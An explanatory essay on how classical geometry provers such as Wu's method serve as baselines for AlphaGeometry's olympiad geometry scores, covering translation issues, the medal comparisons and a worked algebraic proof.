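# Classical geometry provers as baselines for AI results in olympiad geometry

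## AlphaGeometry's claim and the older provers

AlphaGeometry is a program from Google DeepMind and New York University that proves theorems in plane geometry. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Nature, 17 January 2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues reported that it solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest for secondary-school students. The "previous state of the art", a 1978 procedure known as Wu's method, solved ten. The team estimated that an average gold medallist would have solved 25.9.

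DeepMind announced the result on its website the same day. In *AlphaGeometry*, Trinh and Luong (2024) called it "a breakthrough in AI performance", gave the same three figures, and added that the program had kept within the contest's time limits. Press coverage quickly followed. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI software makes a breakthrough in solving geometry problems* (Kahn, 2024) described the result as a significant advance. The Decoder, an AI news site, repeated the figure of ten as the score of the "previous top model", and *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported a new record just short of the gold medallists. The Nature paper ends by claiming that AlphaGeometry is the first program to surpass the average IMO contestant at proving plane geometry theorems.

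Trinh and colleagues compared AlphaGeometry with nine other solvers, whose scores ranged from zero (the language model GPT-4, writing proofs in English) to 18. Wu's method scored ten. The solver that scored 18 combined hand-written rules from an older program with a reasoning engine that the team had just built for AlphaGeometry. It was therefore not strictly a "previous" system, and the abstract and the announcement both used Wu's score for comparison.

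Readers need only AlphaGeometry's score of 25 to know whether a machine can do olympiad geometry, but they also need the earlier score of ten to know how fast machines are improving. The earlier or simpler system against which researchers compare a new result is called the baseline, and a weak baseline makes the same result look like a bigger step. Three months after AlphaGeometry was announced, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran Wu's method on the same 30 problems in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*. They solved 15 with Wu's method alone, 21 by running it alongside AlphaGeometry's own symbolic engine, and 27 by running it alongside the whole of AlphaGeometry. AlphaGeometry's 25 is 15 more than the original baseline of ten, but only four more than the 21. In December 2025, the program in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic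 Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) solved 28 without a neural network.

The choice of baseline also affects estimates of how long machines took to rise from one human level to a higher one. This time matters to anyone planning for AI, because it is how long a machine takes to go from doing a job passably to doing it better than nearly everybody. The average contestant's score on these 30 problems is 15.2. If the best program before 2024 solved ten, machines went from well below the average contestant to nearly gold-medal level in a single publication. But if a method from 1978 could already solve 15, machines may have been capable of scoring just below the average contestant for years before anyone ran the test, and the rest of the improvement was much slower than it looked.

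### What it means for a program to prove an olympiad problem

An IMO paper has six problems worth seven points each, and usually two are geometry. Problem 1 from 2004 is typical of the easier geometry problems. Let ABC be an acute triangle in which AB and AC have different lengths. The circle with diameter BC crosses AB at M and AC at N. Let O be the midpoint of BC, and let the bisectors of angles BAC and MON meet at R. The contestant must show that the circle through B, M and R and the circle through C, N and R have a common point on side BC.

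The statement in such a problem must hold for every triangle of the kind described, so no number of careful drawings can prove it. A contestant writes an argument from the given facts to the conclusion, and a jury marks it, giving part marks for a partial argument.

Before a program can attempt a problem, someone rewrites it in a formal language as a list of constructions, usually one point at a time, followed by the fact to prove. The problem counts as solved, with no partial credit, if the program establishes that this fact follows from the constructions. The proof may be a chain of geometric steps that a person could follow or a calculation too tedious to read.

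A problem's translation can differ from the original. AlphaGeometry's proof of the 2004 problem never used the premise that O is the midpoint of BC, so it proved a more general theorem than the translated statement, and Trinh and colleagues list this among their results. They also note that the original problem requires the common point to lie between B and C, while the general theorem guarantees only that it lies on the line BC.

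### Geometry provers from 1959 to 2008

Geometry was among the first subjects that AI researchers tried. In early spring 1959 Herbert Gelernter's geometry machine, a program of some 20,000 instructions on an IBM 704 computer, proved its first theorem. Its problems came from high-school textbooks and final examinations. It worked backwards from the conclusion, looking for facts that would imply it, then for facts that would imply those. Geometry programs were compared with people from the start. The short history in *Proof-checking Euclid* (2017) reports a claim that Gelernter's system equalled "all but the best" high-school geometry students. According to *FormalGeo* (2023), Arthur Nevins later showed that a program could also do well by working forwards from the given facts, provided it stored them efficiently and limited how it applied its rules. The rule-based half of AlphaGeometry works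 forwards in this way.

The next large step came from Wu Wen-Tsün (not the Wu who co-wrote the AlphaGeometry paper), a Chinese topologist who had worked in pure mathematics since the 1940s. During the Cultural Revolution he had to work alongside the labourers at a computer manufacturer. Wu (2008) recalled in *Selected Works of Wen-Tsun Wu* that the power of the machines struck him there, and that he began to think about using them for mathematics. He was also reading ancient Chinese mathematics, and he credited that reading with starting the second half of his career. He found his method at the end of 1976 and the beginning of 1977 and set it out in a 1978 paper on "the mechanization of theorem-proving in elementary geometry".

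By 1948 the logician Alfred Tarski had described a procedure for deciding any statement in elementary geometry, but it needs so much computation that nobody could use it on an interesting theorem. Wu gave up some of that generality. His method applies only to theorems whose hypotheses and conclusion are all equations. *Basic principles of mechanical theorem proving in elementary geometries* (Wu, 1986) explains that this leaves out theorems that involve order, such as a point lying between two others. The last condition of the 2004 problem is of this kind. The method still covers most of the classical theorems about lines and circles, and it was fast enough on those to be useful.

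Shang-Ching Chou, at the University of Texas at Austin, implemented the method in software during the 1980s. His program proved 512 theorems, including nearly all the famous ones. *Computer Assisted Proofs and Automated Methods in Mathematics Education* (2023) quotes a passage that dates the "real flourishing of the field" from this period and credits Wu. Within a few years, three groups were doing the same work with Gröbner bases, another technique for handling systems of polynomials. In a master's thesis that Sinha and colleagues cite, Peter Novotný used Gröbner bases to prove 11 of 17 IMO geometry problems set between 1984 and 2003, though he had to add the conditions that exclude collapsed figures by hand.

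These programs could determine whether a theorem was true, but a student could learn little from their output. *Proof-checking Euclid* points to polynomials with hundreds of variables, and notes that calculating with them establishes a theorem without deriving it from the axioms of geometry. Chou and others therefore looked for methods that produce readable proofs. One result was the deductive database, which Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang described in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 2000. It applies a fixed list of geometric rules to the facts of a figure, adds whatever follows, and repeats until no new fact appears. In *Building Dynamic Mathematical Models with Geometry Expert*, Gao demonstrated the method in a program called Geometry Expert (GEX). The user draws a diagram, and the program lists every property it can derive from the rules, with a proof for each.

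Its successor is Java Geometry Expert (JGEX), a free program that Zheng Ye, Chou and Gao presented at a workshop in Shanghai in September 2008, according to the citation in *Newclid* (2024). JGEX contains both Wu's method and a deductive database. The disputed baseline also comes from JGEX, since Trinh and colleagues used an existing implementation of Wu's method, with a limit of 48 hours per problem, and Sinha and colleagues used JGEX for their later run. The scores of 10 and 15 both measure one program's implementation of the method.

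### Two families of prover, and AlphaGeometry

Algebraic provers give every point a pair of coordinates and turn the statements about the figure into polynomial equations. They check by calculation whether the equation for the conclusion follows from the equations for the hypotheses.

Rule-based provers, which many papers call synthetic, work only with geometric facts, such as equal angles, parallel lines, and points on a common circle. They search for a chain of steps from the hypotheses to the conclusion, each applying a known rule.

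Before 2024, specialists generally considered algebraic provers stronger than rule-based ones. Trinh and colleagues repeat that judgment and also grant that Wu's method and Gröbner bases can in theory decide all 30 of their test problems. In practice, algebraic provers run out of time or memory because the intermediate polynomials can grow enormous. The ten problems solved by Wu's method therefore show how far one implementation got before it ran out of resources, and a better implementation or a better translation of the problems could raise that number without any new idea about geometry. A rule-based prover isn't guaranteed to decide every problem, even in theory. Baeta and Quaresma (2023), in *Towards a geometry deductive database prover*, note that the number of theorems a deductive database can prove depends on the rules the programmer chose.

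AlphaGeometry belongs to the rule-based family and combines a symbolic engine with a neural language model. The engine joins a deductive database to a new module for calculating with angles, ratios and distances. It runs first and derives everything it can. If the conclusion is not among the results, the language model proposes an auxiliary point, which is a point added to the original figure to make a proof possible. The engine then starts again with the larger figure, and the two alternate until a proof appears or the program reaches its limit. In the paper's simplest example, which proves that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model adds the midpoint of the third side and the engine then completes the proof. There are infinitely many points one could add to any figure, and people usually describe choosing a useful one as the insight in olympiad geometry. Earlier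 programs chose points using rules that experts had written, whereas AlphaGeometry's language model learned to choose them by training on 100 million theorems and proofs that the team generated by machine from random figures. About nine million of these examples contained auxiliary points.

AI has since moved well past this test. AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of all the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, against 54% for the first AlphaGeometry, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). At the 2024 IMO, AlphaGeometry2 and a second DeepMind program for the other subjects together finished one point below the gold-medal cutoff. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold level on the whole contest with proofs in ordinary language and no geometry engine, according to *An Open Recipe for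 IMO Gold* (2026). The first AlphaGeometry's 2024 result is still useful in a narrower way, because the problems, the translations and much of the software are public. Other researchers could therefore rerun the old methods, which rarely happens after a widely publicized result.

The conclusions we can draw from the jump from ten to 25 depend on three questions. First, how many of the 30 problems could the old methods have solved all along, with decent software and a fair test? Second, of the problems AlphaGeometry solved beyond those, how many were due to the neural network, and how many to a better engine or more computing power? Third, given those answers, how long did machines actually take to get from the level of an average contestant to that of a gold medallist?

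## The thirty problems and the medal scale

No suitable collection of machine-readable olympiad geometry problems existed when the AlphaGeometry team needed one. The standard sets of formal contest problems left geometry out because Lean and other general-purpose proof languages still lacked much of the vocabulary for it. Trieu Trinh, a member of the team, therefore collected IMO geometry problems set between 2000 and 2022 and translated them by hand into a narrower language. The scores of 10, 15, 21, 25 and 28 come from the resulting test set, IMO-AG-30.

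### Translating a problem

The language resembles those in JGEX and similar programs. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, it has nine kinds of statement, covering equal lengths, equal angles, equal ratios, parallel and perpendicular lines, points on a common line or circle, and angles or ratios with a fixed value. At most two conditions may define a new point, so that the program can draw the figure one point at a time. The language cannot express that one length is greater than another or that a point moves along a circle, nor can it express a problem whose answer is the size of an angle. Excluding combinatorial geometry, Trinh and colleagues could express 75% of IMO geometry problems in the language.

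Problem 1 from 2000 is typical. In Art of Problem Solving's *2000 IMO Problems*, two circles intersect at M and N, a line is tangent to them at A and B, and M is closer to this line than N is. The line through M parallel to AB meets the circles again at C and D. Lines AC and BD meet at E, and lines AN and BN meet CD at P and Q. The contestant must show that EP = EQ. In the formal version, G1 and G2 are the centres of the circles.

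| Formal text | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `a b = segment a b` | Take any segment AB. |
| `g1 = on_tline g1 a a b` | G1 lies on the perpendicular to AB at A. |
| `g2 = on_tline g2 b b a` | G2 lies on the perpendicular to AB at B. |
| `m = on_circle m g1 a, on_circle m g2 b` | M lies on the circle around G1 through A and on the circle around G2 through B. |
| `n = on_circle n g1 a, on_circle n g2 b` | N lies on the same two circles. |
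| `c = on_pline c m a b, on_circle c g1 a` | C lies on the parallel to AB through M and on the circle around G1. |
| `d = on_pline d m a b, on_circle d g2 b` | D lies on the same parallel and on the circle around G2. |
| `e = on_line e a c, on_line e b d` | E lies on AC and on BD. |
| `p = on_line p a n, on_line p c d` | P lies on AN and on CD. |
| `q = on_line q b n, on_line q c d` | Q lies on BN and on CD. |
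| `? cong e p e q` | Prove that EP = EQ. |

The formal text places each centre on a perpendicular to AB instead of mentioning tangents. The two are equivalent because a tangent is perpendicular to the radius at the point of contact. The text also omits the condition that M is nearer to AB, so M and N have identical definitions and only their positions in the drawn figure distinguish them. The omission is harmless here because EP = EQ holds whichever crossing point is called M.

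A similar omission matters in Problem 2 from 2002. Contestants had to prove that a certain point is the incentre of a triangle, the centre of the circle that touches all three sides from inside. This is true only because the problem requires a certain angle to be less than 120 degrees. Without that condition, the point could be an excentre, the centre of a circle that touches one side from outside and the extensions of the other two. The language cannot express inequalities, so the translated problem only requires proving that the point is one or the other. Joseph Myers, a former IMO gold medallist, raised the case in January 2024 during a discussion of AlphaGeometry on the Zulip chat of the Lean formal-proof community. He wrote that contestants who failed to use the angle condition could get at most six of the seven marks.

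AlphaGeometry's software could not handle a statement with two goals, so Trinh split the 2002 problem into two entries, one for each of two angle bisectors through a point. He also split Problem 1 from 2008. LMCRC's *imo_ag_30*, a guide to the test set from the group that rebuilt AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine as Newclid, therefore lists 28 IMO problems behind the 30 entries. AlphaGeometry proved both halves of the 2002 problem but only one half of the 2008 problem, so its 25 solved entries amount to 23 of the 28 original problems.

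The mathematician Heather Macbeth, who had read the Nature paper before publication, wrote in the same discussion that the score was "more like 21/32". She objected to four of the 25 successes. Two problems (2003 P4 and 2004 P5) asked for a proof of an "if and only if" statement, but the translation kept only one direction. In 2005 P5, contestants had to show that a point with a certain property exists, but the translation specified the point. The fourth was the half-solved problem from 2008. Macbeth also listed five problems that the language could apparently have expressed but that were missing from the set. LMCRC names three of these and suggests they were missing because their statements impose more conditions on the figure than the program's drawing routine could handle.

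Macbeth still found the result impressive, and added that the older provers' scores of four to ten were already better than any AI result previously reported on IMO problems. On this view, part of the advance came from assembling a test set and giving old programs enough computing power to attempt it.

### From marks to problems solved

Trinh and colleagues put contestants on the same scale as machines by dividing their marks by seven. A mark of four out of seven becomes 0.57 of a problem, and the fractions add up to a score out of 30. A machine gets one point for a proof and zero for anything else. Sinha and colleagues list average scores of 15.2 for all contestants, 19.3 for bronze medallists, 22.9 for silver medallists and 25.9 for gold medallists. The average contestant therefore earned about 3.5 marks out of seven per problem, and the average gold medallist about six.

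The problems come from more than two decades of contests, so no one person sat them all. The "average gold medallist" is a composite of people who won their medals in different years, on algebra, number theory and combinatorics as well as geometry.

One team's results at the 2015 IMO illustrate the conversion. The set includes two geometry problems from that year, Problems 3 and 4. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* lists the six members' marks on Problem 4 as 7, 7, 2, 3, 7 and 7, which total 33 out of 42, an average of 0.79 of a problem. All six scored zero on Problem 3. The average team member therefore solved 0.79 problems out of two, while AlphaGeometry solved both.

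If the team had been scored by the same rule as the machines, only its four complete solutions to Problem 4 would have counted, and its average would have been 0.67. The other 0.12 came from partial credit for unfinished solutions. Partial credit raises the human averages across the whole set, so this part of the comparison favours people. The weaker groups probably gain the most, since gold medallists usually finish their solutions.

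The marking itself is more lenient towards machines. IMO markers deduct marks for gaps in an argument, whereas a program was normally credited with solving a problem if it reported a proof. Trinh and colleagues did send AlphaGeometry's solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems to the coach of the US team, who recommended full marks. But *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* later identified a mistake in the published proof of 2020 P1, which assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. The paper therefore credits AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25.

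Time limits also favour the machines. The first-day paper of IMO (2000) allowed four and a half hours for three problems, or an hour and a half each, and contestants had to divide that time between geometry and other subjects. AlphaGeometry needed four graphics processors and 250 parallel workers to stay within the same limits. Wu's method was allowed 48 hours per problem, and contestants given that long would surely have scored more than 15.2.

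Hand translation helps the machines more than the time limit does, judging by the cases that Myers and Macbeth found. A contestant has to read the problem, draw the figure and notice which conditions matter. Trinh did the reading for the program and sometimes left out the condition that cost contestants a mark. If one accepts all four of Macbeth's objections and keeps the human averages unchanged, AlphaGeometry's score falls from 25 to 21, which is below the average silver medallist. Only three problems separate silver from gold on this scale, so a few decisions about translation can change the medal level a program reaches.

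Trinh answered many of these points in the discussion and agreed that the comparison with people was imperfect. He had meant it to give an intuitive sense of AlphaGeometry's level, and he regretted that the press had paid more attention to it than to the comparison with other programs. That second comparison is more reliable, because a generous translation gives the same advantage to every prover that receives it.

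### Fifty problems instead of thirty

IMO-AG-30 contains only problems that the first AlphaGeometry's language could express. Leaving out the others makes sense for comparing provers, but contestants cannot exclude problems from their exam. The AlphaGeometry2 team later assembled all 45 geometry problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2024. Splits like those described above turned these into 50 formal problems, which the team named IMO-AG-50. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* gives the medallists' averages on both sets.

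| | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-AG-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 30 | 42 |

On the smaller set, AlphaGeometry is less than one problem short of the average gold medallist. On the larger set, the same program is level with the average bronze medallist and almost 14 problems short of the average gold medallist.

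Subtracting one column from the other gives the scores on the 20 additional problems. The average gold medallist scored 15.0, the silver medallist 11.0, the bronze medallist 7.8 and AlphaGeometry two. The extra problems are harder for people too, since gold medallists earned 75% of the marks on them against 86% on the original 30. But most of AlphaGeometry's loss came from the limits of its language rather than from difficulty. The language could express only 33 of the 50 problems (66%), so AlphaGeometry scored zero on the other 17 without attempting them. The missing types included problems about moving points, problems that ask for an angle, and problems that add lengths or angles. AlphaGeometry solved 82% of the 33 it could attempt, about the same rate as on the original 30.

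AlphaGeometry's score of 25 out of 30 is a reasonable measure of how well it proves a theorem once somebody has stated it in the right form. Its score of 27 out of 50 is a better test of the claim that a machine had nearly reached gold-medal level at IMO geometry, and it does not support that claim. AlphaGeometry2, whose wider language covers 88% of the 50 problems, solved 42 and passed the gold medallists' average. Its developers describe it as the first program to do so, arguing that the earlier claim by Sinha and colleagues rested on a subset of the IMO's problems. The same objection applies to the claim about their own first program. Their comparison lists no score for Wu's method on the 50 problems, so readers cannot check whether the jump from ten to 25 holds on the full set.

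Using easier problems also affects the comparison between programs. Trinh and colleagues ran their provers on 231 problems drawn from textbooks, regional olympiads and well-known theorems. Wu's method solved 75% of them and AlphaGeometry 98.7%, compared with 33% and 83% on IMO-AG-30. AlphaGeometry thus solved two and a half times as many problems as Wu's method on IMO-AG-30, but only about 1.3 times as many on the easier set. The ratio cannot be large when the baseline already solves most of the problems. Nearly 20 of the easier problems also appeared among the theorems generated to train AlphaGeometry, while the team found none of the IMO problems there.

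### How hard the thirty problems are

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* suggests that IMO-AG-30 may be too easy to separate strong provers and too small to rank them reliably. It takes difficulty ratings from ShuZhiMi, a program for olympiad mathematics inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. ShuZhiMi users rate problems from 1 (easy) to 7 (hard), and a problem's difficulty is the average of their ratings. This scale is unrelated to the seven marks available for each problem at the IMO. The 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 have an average difficulty of 2.85, with 21 rated below 3 and none as high as 6.

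For a harder test, the team began with more than 2,000 contest problems from the Art of Problem Solving website. They used the language model GPT-4o to translate the problems into a formal language, but fewer than 20% of the translations passed a numerical check, and people corrected the rest by hand where they could. This left more than 1,000 problems. The team kept those that had a difficulty rating and added about 50 from ShuZhiMi, for a total of 409. Their average rating is 3.47. About 39% are rated below 3, compared with 70% of IMO-AG-30, and 22 problems are rated 6 or higher.

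App users' ratings are a rough measure of difficulty, and a gap of 0.62 on a seven-point scale is not large. Still, the ratings seem to track difficulty, since every prover the team tested on the 409 problems solved a smaller share in each higher band. The problems' positions on the IMO papers are also consistent with the gap in ratings. Problems 1 and 4 are normally the easiest on their day of the exam, and Problems 3 and 6 the hardest. In LMCRC's list, 16 of the 30 entries come from Problems 1 and 4, eight from Problems 2 and 5, and six from Problems 3 and 6. AlphaGeometry solved three of those last six.

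## How Wu's method proves a theorem with polynomials

Wu's method turns a statement about points and lines into polynomial equations, then tests the statement by repeated division. It does not add auxiliary points or search for a clever idea.

The proof that the diagonals of a square are perpendicular is short enough to follow in full. The coordinates and equations below come from *Proving olympiad geometry theorems on a superconducting quantum processor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used the theorem as a test case.

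### From a figure to equations

A prover begins by giving every point a pair of coordinates. Both are free if the point can lie anywhere, and dependent if the construction determines the point. Equations link the dependent coordinates to earlier ones. *Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry* (Marić, Petrović and colleagues, 2012) gives typical translations of geometric conditions into equations. If A is the midpoint of BC, then 2xa = xb + xc, and the same holds for the y-coordinates. If A, B and C lie on one line, then (xa − xb)(yb − yc) = (ya − yb)(xb − xc).

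Moving or turning a figure doesn't change its lengths or angles, so the prover can put one free point at the origin and another on an axis. For the square, this gives A = (0, 0), B = (x1, 0), C = (x3, x2) and D = (x5, x4), where the digits are only labels. This leaves five unknown coordinates instead of eight and shortens the equations. When multiplied out, the equation for AB ⊥ AD has one term instead of eight.

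| Hypothesis | Equation | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| AB ⊥ AD | x1x5 = 0 | x5 = 0 |
| AB ∥ CD | x1(x4 − x2) = 0 | x4 − x2 = 0 |
| AD ∥ BC | x2x5 − x4(x3 − x1) = 0 | x3 − x1 = 0 |
| AB = BC | x2² + (x3 − x1)² − x1² = 0 | x2² − x1² = 0 |

The conclusion, AC ⊥ BD, becomes x3x5 + x2x4 − x1x3 = 0.

The simplified column depends on two assumptions, x1 ≠ 0 and x4 ≠ 0. If x1 were zero, A and B would be the same point, so Wang and colleagues assume x1 ≠ 0 and cancel it from the equation for AB ∥ CD and from x1x5 = 0, which leaves x5 = 0. Substituting x5 = 0 into the equation for AD ∥ BC gives x4(x3 − x1) = 0. If x4 were also zero, D would coincide with A, so they assume x4 ≠ 0 and cancel it, which leaves x3 = x1. Substituting x3 = x1 shortens the equation for AB = BC.

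### Triangular form

The simplified equations are in triangular form, which means that each one introduces a single new dependent coordinate. The table is read from the bottom up, starting with x1, the free coordinate that sets the size of the square. The equation x2² − x1² = 0 then gives x2 = x1 or x2 = −x1, and the equations above it determine x3, x4 and x5 in turn. The two values of x2 correspond to squares drawn above and below AB, and a single calculation covers both.

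Most problems do not start out in triangular form, so the prover uses one hypothesis to remove a coordinate from another and repeats this until the system is triangular. Wu based this part of the method on the work of Joseph Ritt, an American mathematician who had developed an algebraic theory of differential equations.

Many constructions produce a triangular system almost automatically. Wu listed ten ways of introducing points and lines by joining, intersecting and drawing parallels. Their equations are linear in the new coordinates, so the prover can solve for each one as a fraction made of earlier coordinates. Dongming Wang's *On Wu's Method for Proving Constructive Geometric Theorems* (1989) adds five more, some involving perpendiculars. It also cites Chou's observation that most theorems of elementary geometry can take this linear form, which helps explain how one program could prove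 512 of them. Circles are harder to handle because a line generally crosses a circle at two points, and describing both requires a quadratic equation.

### Pseudo-division

Ordinary polynomial division starts by dividing one leading coefficient by another. In a geometry problem those coefficients contain other coordinates, so this would fill the calculation with fractions. Pseudo-division avoids the fractions by first multiplying the dividend by a power of the divisor's leading coefficient.

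Let P be the polynomial to reduce, Q the divisor, and y the coordinate to remove. Write L(P) and L(Q) for the coefficients of the highest power of y in each, and d for the difference between those two powers. One step replaces P with

L(Q) · P − L(P) · y^d · Q.

The highest power of y cancels. The prover repeats the step until the power of y is lower than in Q, and the polynomial left at the end is the pseudo-remainder R. After t steps the calculation amounts to

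L(Q)^t · P = A · Q + R,

where A is the accumulated quotient.

For example, take P = y² and Q = ay − b. The first step gives a·y² − y(ay − b) = by. The second gives a·by − b(ay − b) = b². Combining them gives a²y² = (ay + b)(ay − b) + b². The remainder b² does not contain y, but P is now multiplied by a².

When Q is a hypothesis, Q = 0 for every figure the theorem describes, so the formula reduces to L(Q)^t · P = R. If R is also zero, then either P = 0, which is the desired result, or L(Q) = 0. To conclude that P = 0, the prover must therefore assume that L(Q) is not zero, an assumption called a non-degeneracy condition.

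### The square, one division at a time

The prover now divides the conclusion by the triangular hypotheses, starting with the coordinate introduced last.

| Coordinate removed | Hypothesis used | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| x5 | x5 = 0 | x2x4 − x1x3 |
| x4 | x4 − x2 = 0 | x2² − x1x3 |
| x3 | x3 − x1 = 0 | x2² − x1² |
| x2 | x2² − x1² = 0 | 0 |

To remove x5, the prover subtracts x3 · x5 from the conclusion. To remove x4, it subtracts x2(x4 − x2), and to remove x3, it adds x1(x3 − x1). The result is identical to the last hypothesis, so subtracting that hypothesis leaves zero. Adding up the steps gives

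x3x5 + x2x4 − x1x3 = x3 · x5 + x2(x4 − x2) − x1(x3 − x1) + (x2² − x1²).

Anyone can check this identity by multiplying out the right side. For a square with x1 and x4 nonzero, every hypothesis on the right equals zero, so the conclusion on the left does too.

All the leading coefficients in these divisions are 1 because the prover has already cancelled the factors x1 and x4 from the hypotheses. If it had kept the factor x1 in x1x5 = 0, pseudo-division would have multiplied the conclusion by x1 and left x1(x2x4 − x1x3). The condition x1 ≠ 0 would then have come from the division itself.

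Larger problems follow the same pattern. With hypotheses f1, …, fk and conclusion g, a successful run produces an identity

c · g = h1f1 + … + hkfk,

where c is a product of leading coefficients and the h's are polynomials collected along the way. For any figure that satisfies the hypotheses, the right side is zero. The conclusion therefore holds wherever c is not zero.

### Non-degeneracy conditions

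The square theorem fails without the condition x4 ≠ 0. If D coincides with A and C is at (2x1, 0), all four points lie on one line, with x2 = x4 = x5 = 0 and x3 = 2x1. The equations for the hypotheses AB ⊥ AD, AB ∥ CD and AD ∥ BC all reduce to 0 = 0, and the equation for AB = BC holds because B is halfway between A and C. But the left side of the conclusion equals −2x1², which is not zero, so the conclusion fails.

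The theorem remains true without x1 ≠ 0. If A and B coincide, then AB = BC forces C onto the same point, and the conclusion becomes 0 = 0. The procedure requires the condition only because it has to cancel x1.

Unnecessary conditions also appear in harder theorems. In Simson's theorem, the feet of the perpendiculars from a point on the circle through a triangle's corners to the three sides lie on one line. When Marić and colleagues applied Wu's method to it, one resulting condition ruled out a right angle at corner B. The theorem also holds for right-angled triangles, but they had to prove that case in a separate run with different coordinates.

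Traditional geometry proofs also have hidden conditions. Wu pointed out that most theorems of elementary geometry hold only for non-degenerate figures, although textbooks rarely mention it. For example, the altitudes of a triangle meet at one point only if its three corners don't lie on a line. Traditional proofs rely on earlier theorems too, each with its own unstated exceptions. Wu thought nobody could realistically check all these exceptions, even for a moderately complex theorem. His method at least lists the conditions its proof needs.

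The list of conditions also needs checking. Suppose a careless translation forces A and B to coincide, so that x1 = 0 follows from the hypotheses. Then x1 times any conclusion is zero, and the prover can "prove" anything under the condition x1 ≠ 0. Dongming Wang therefore insists on also testing whether the hypotheses contradict any of the conditions, and his program did this automatically.

A user also has to know what the conditions mean geometrically. OpenGeoProver, a Java program by Marić and colleagues, tries to match each polynomial to a familiar relation between points, such as three points on a line, but it cannot do this for every polynomial.

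### When the remainder is not zero

A non-zero remainder can reveal a missing hypothesis. If we leave out AB = BC, the figure is only a rectangle, and the division stops at x2² − x1². Setting this to zero gives back the missing hypothesis, because a rectangle's diagonals are perpendicular exactly when its sides are equal. Dongming Wang used this technique to look for new theorems. He created a proposition, calculated the remainder, and checked whether any of its factors had a geometric meaning that he could add as a hypothesis.

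Sometimes the conclusion is true for only some of the figures that the equations allow. In the square, for example, the claim that x2 = x1 means that C lies on a particular side of AB. Dividing x2 − x1 by x2² − x1² leaves x2 − x1 as the remainder, because the divisor has the higher power of x2. But the divisor factors into (x2 − x1)(x2 + x1), and the claim holds on the branch where the first factor is zero and fails on the branch where the second is. *Automated Generation of Geometric Theorems from Images of Diagrams* (2014) uses the term "partially true" for propositions that hold on at least one branch but not all.

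This matters for the olympiad problems because circles often create such branches. The translation of Problem 1 from 2000 defines C as a point on both the parallel through M and a circle through M. The point M meets both requirements, so C = M is a second solution, for which the conclusion EP = EQ is generally false. A prover has to exclude this solution before it can prove the theorem.

One remedy is to describe the construction differently. Dongming Wang gives the example of a theorem about two lines through a point S, one cutting a circle at A and C and the other at B and D. Defining C as a point on both line SA and the circle would allow C = A. Wang instead defined C as the reflection of A across the perpendicular from the circle's centre to the line, which gives the correct point and needs only linear equations. A prover's chance of success can therefore depend heavily on how the theorem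 is translated into equations.

The simplest form of Wu's method does not split a system into branches, so a non-zero remainder does not show that a theorem is false. The complete form splits the system and tests the conclusion on each branch. *Formalizing Wu-Ritt Method in Lean 4* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the triangular systems produced by this splitting together have exactly the solutions of the original equations, provided one leaves out the points where leading coefficients vanish.

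### The Gröbner basis method

Bruno Buchberger introduced Gröbner bases in 1965, more than a decade before Wu found his method. A prover that uses them also checks whether the conclusion g is a combination h1f1 + … + hkfk of the hypotheses, but it prepares the hypotheses differently.

Dividing by the original hypotheses can give the wrong answer. Suppose the hypotheses are xy − 1 = 0 and y² − 1 = 0, and the conclusion is xy² − x = 0. The conclusion follows because xy² − x = x(y² − 1). But a program that starts with xy − 1 will subtract y(xy − 1) and get y − x, which neither hypothesis can reduce.

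Buchberger's algorithm adds y − x to the list because it also follows from the hypotheses. The algorithm then combines other pairs of polynomials so that their leading terms cancel, and adds any result that it cannot reduce to zero. When no new polynomial appears, the list is a Gröbner basis. Dividing g by this list leaves a remainder of zero exactly when g is a combination of the original hypotheses.

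Sometimes the conclusion g = 0 follows from the hypotheses even though only a power of g, not g itself, is a combination of the hypothesis polynomials. For example, x² = 0 implies x = 0, but x is not a multiple of x². Provers handle this by adding the equation z · g = 1 to the hypotheses, where z is a new unknown. This equation can hold only where g is not zero, so if the enlarged system has no solution, g must be zero whenever the hypotheses hold.

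The two methods also differ in how they obtain non-degeneracy conditions. Wu's method takes them from leading coefficients. A Gröbner basis prover can find them by treating the free coordinates as constants and recording every denominator that appears in the calculation. Marić and colleagues note that the general-purpose solver in the proof assistant Isabelle does not do this, so the user may have to supply the conditions, as Novotný did. The user can write a condition such as x4 ≠ 0 as the equation w · x4 = 1, which has no solution for w when x4 is zero.

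### Complex numbers and the order of points

With enough time and memory, the complete form of Wu's method and the Gröbner basis method can both decide whether a conclusion follows from equations and non-degeneracy conditions. But both methods allow the coordinates to be complex numbers, such as the square root of −1, whereas the points in an actual figure have real coordinates.

The reason is Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, which guarantees that g is zero at every complex solution of the hypotheses exactly when some power of g is a combination of the hypothesis polynomials. Real solutions have no equally simple test, and Tarski's procedure, which covers them, is too slow.

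Because every real number is also a complex number, a theorem that holds for all complex coordinates holds for every real figure. The converse can fail. If the segment from (0, 0) to (x, y) has length zero, then x² + y² = 0. This implies x = 0 for real numbers, but not for complex numbers, since x = 1 and y = i also satisfy the equation. An algebraic prover therefore cannot infer that x = 0. According to Marić and colleagues, Wu's main insight was that a remarkable number of geometric theorems remain true for complex coordinates.

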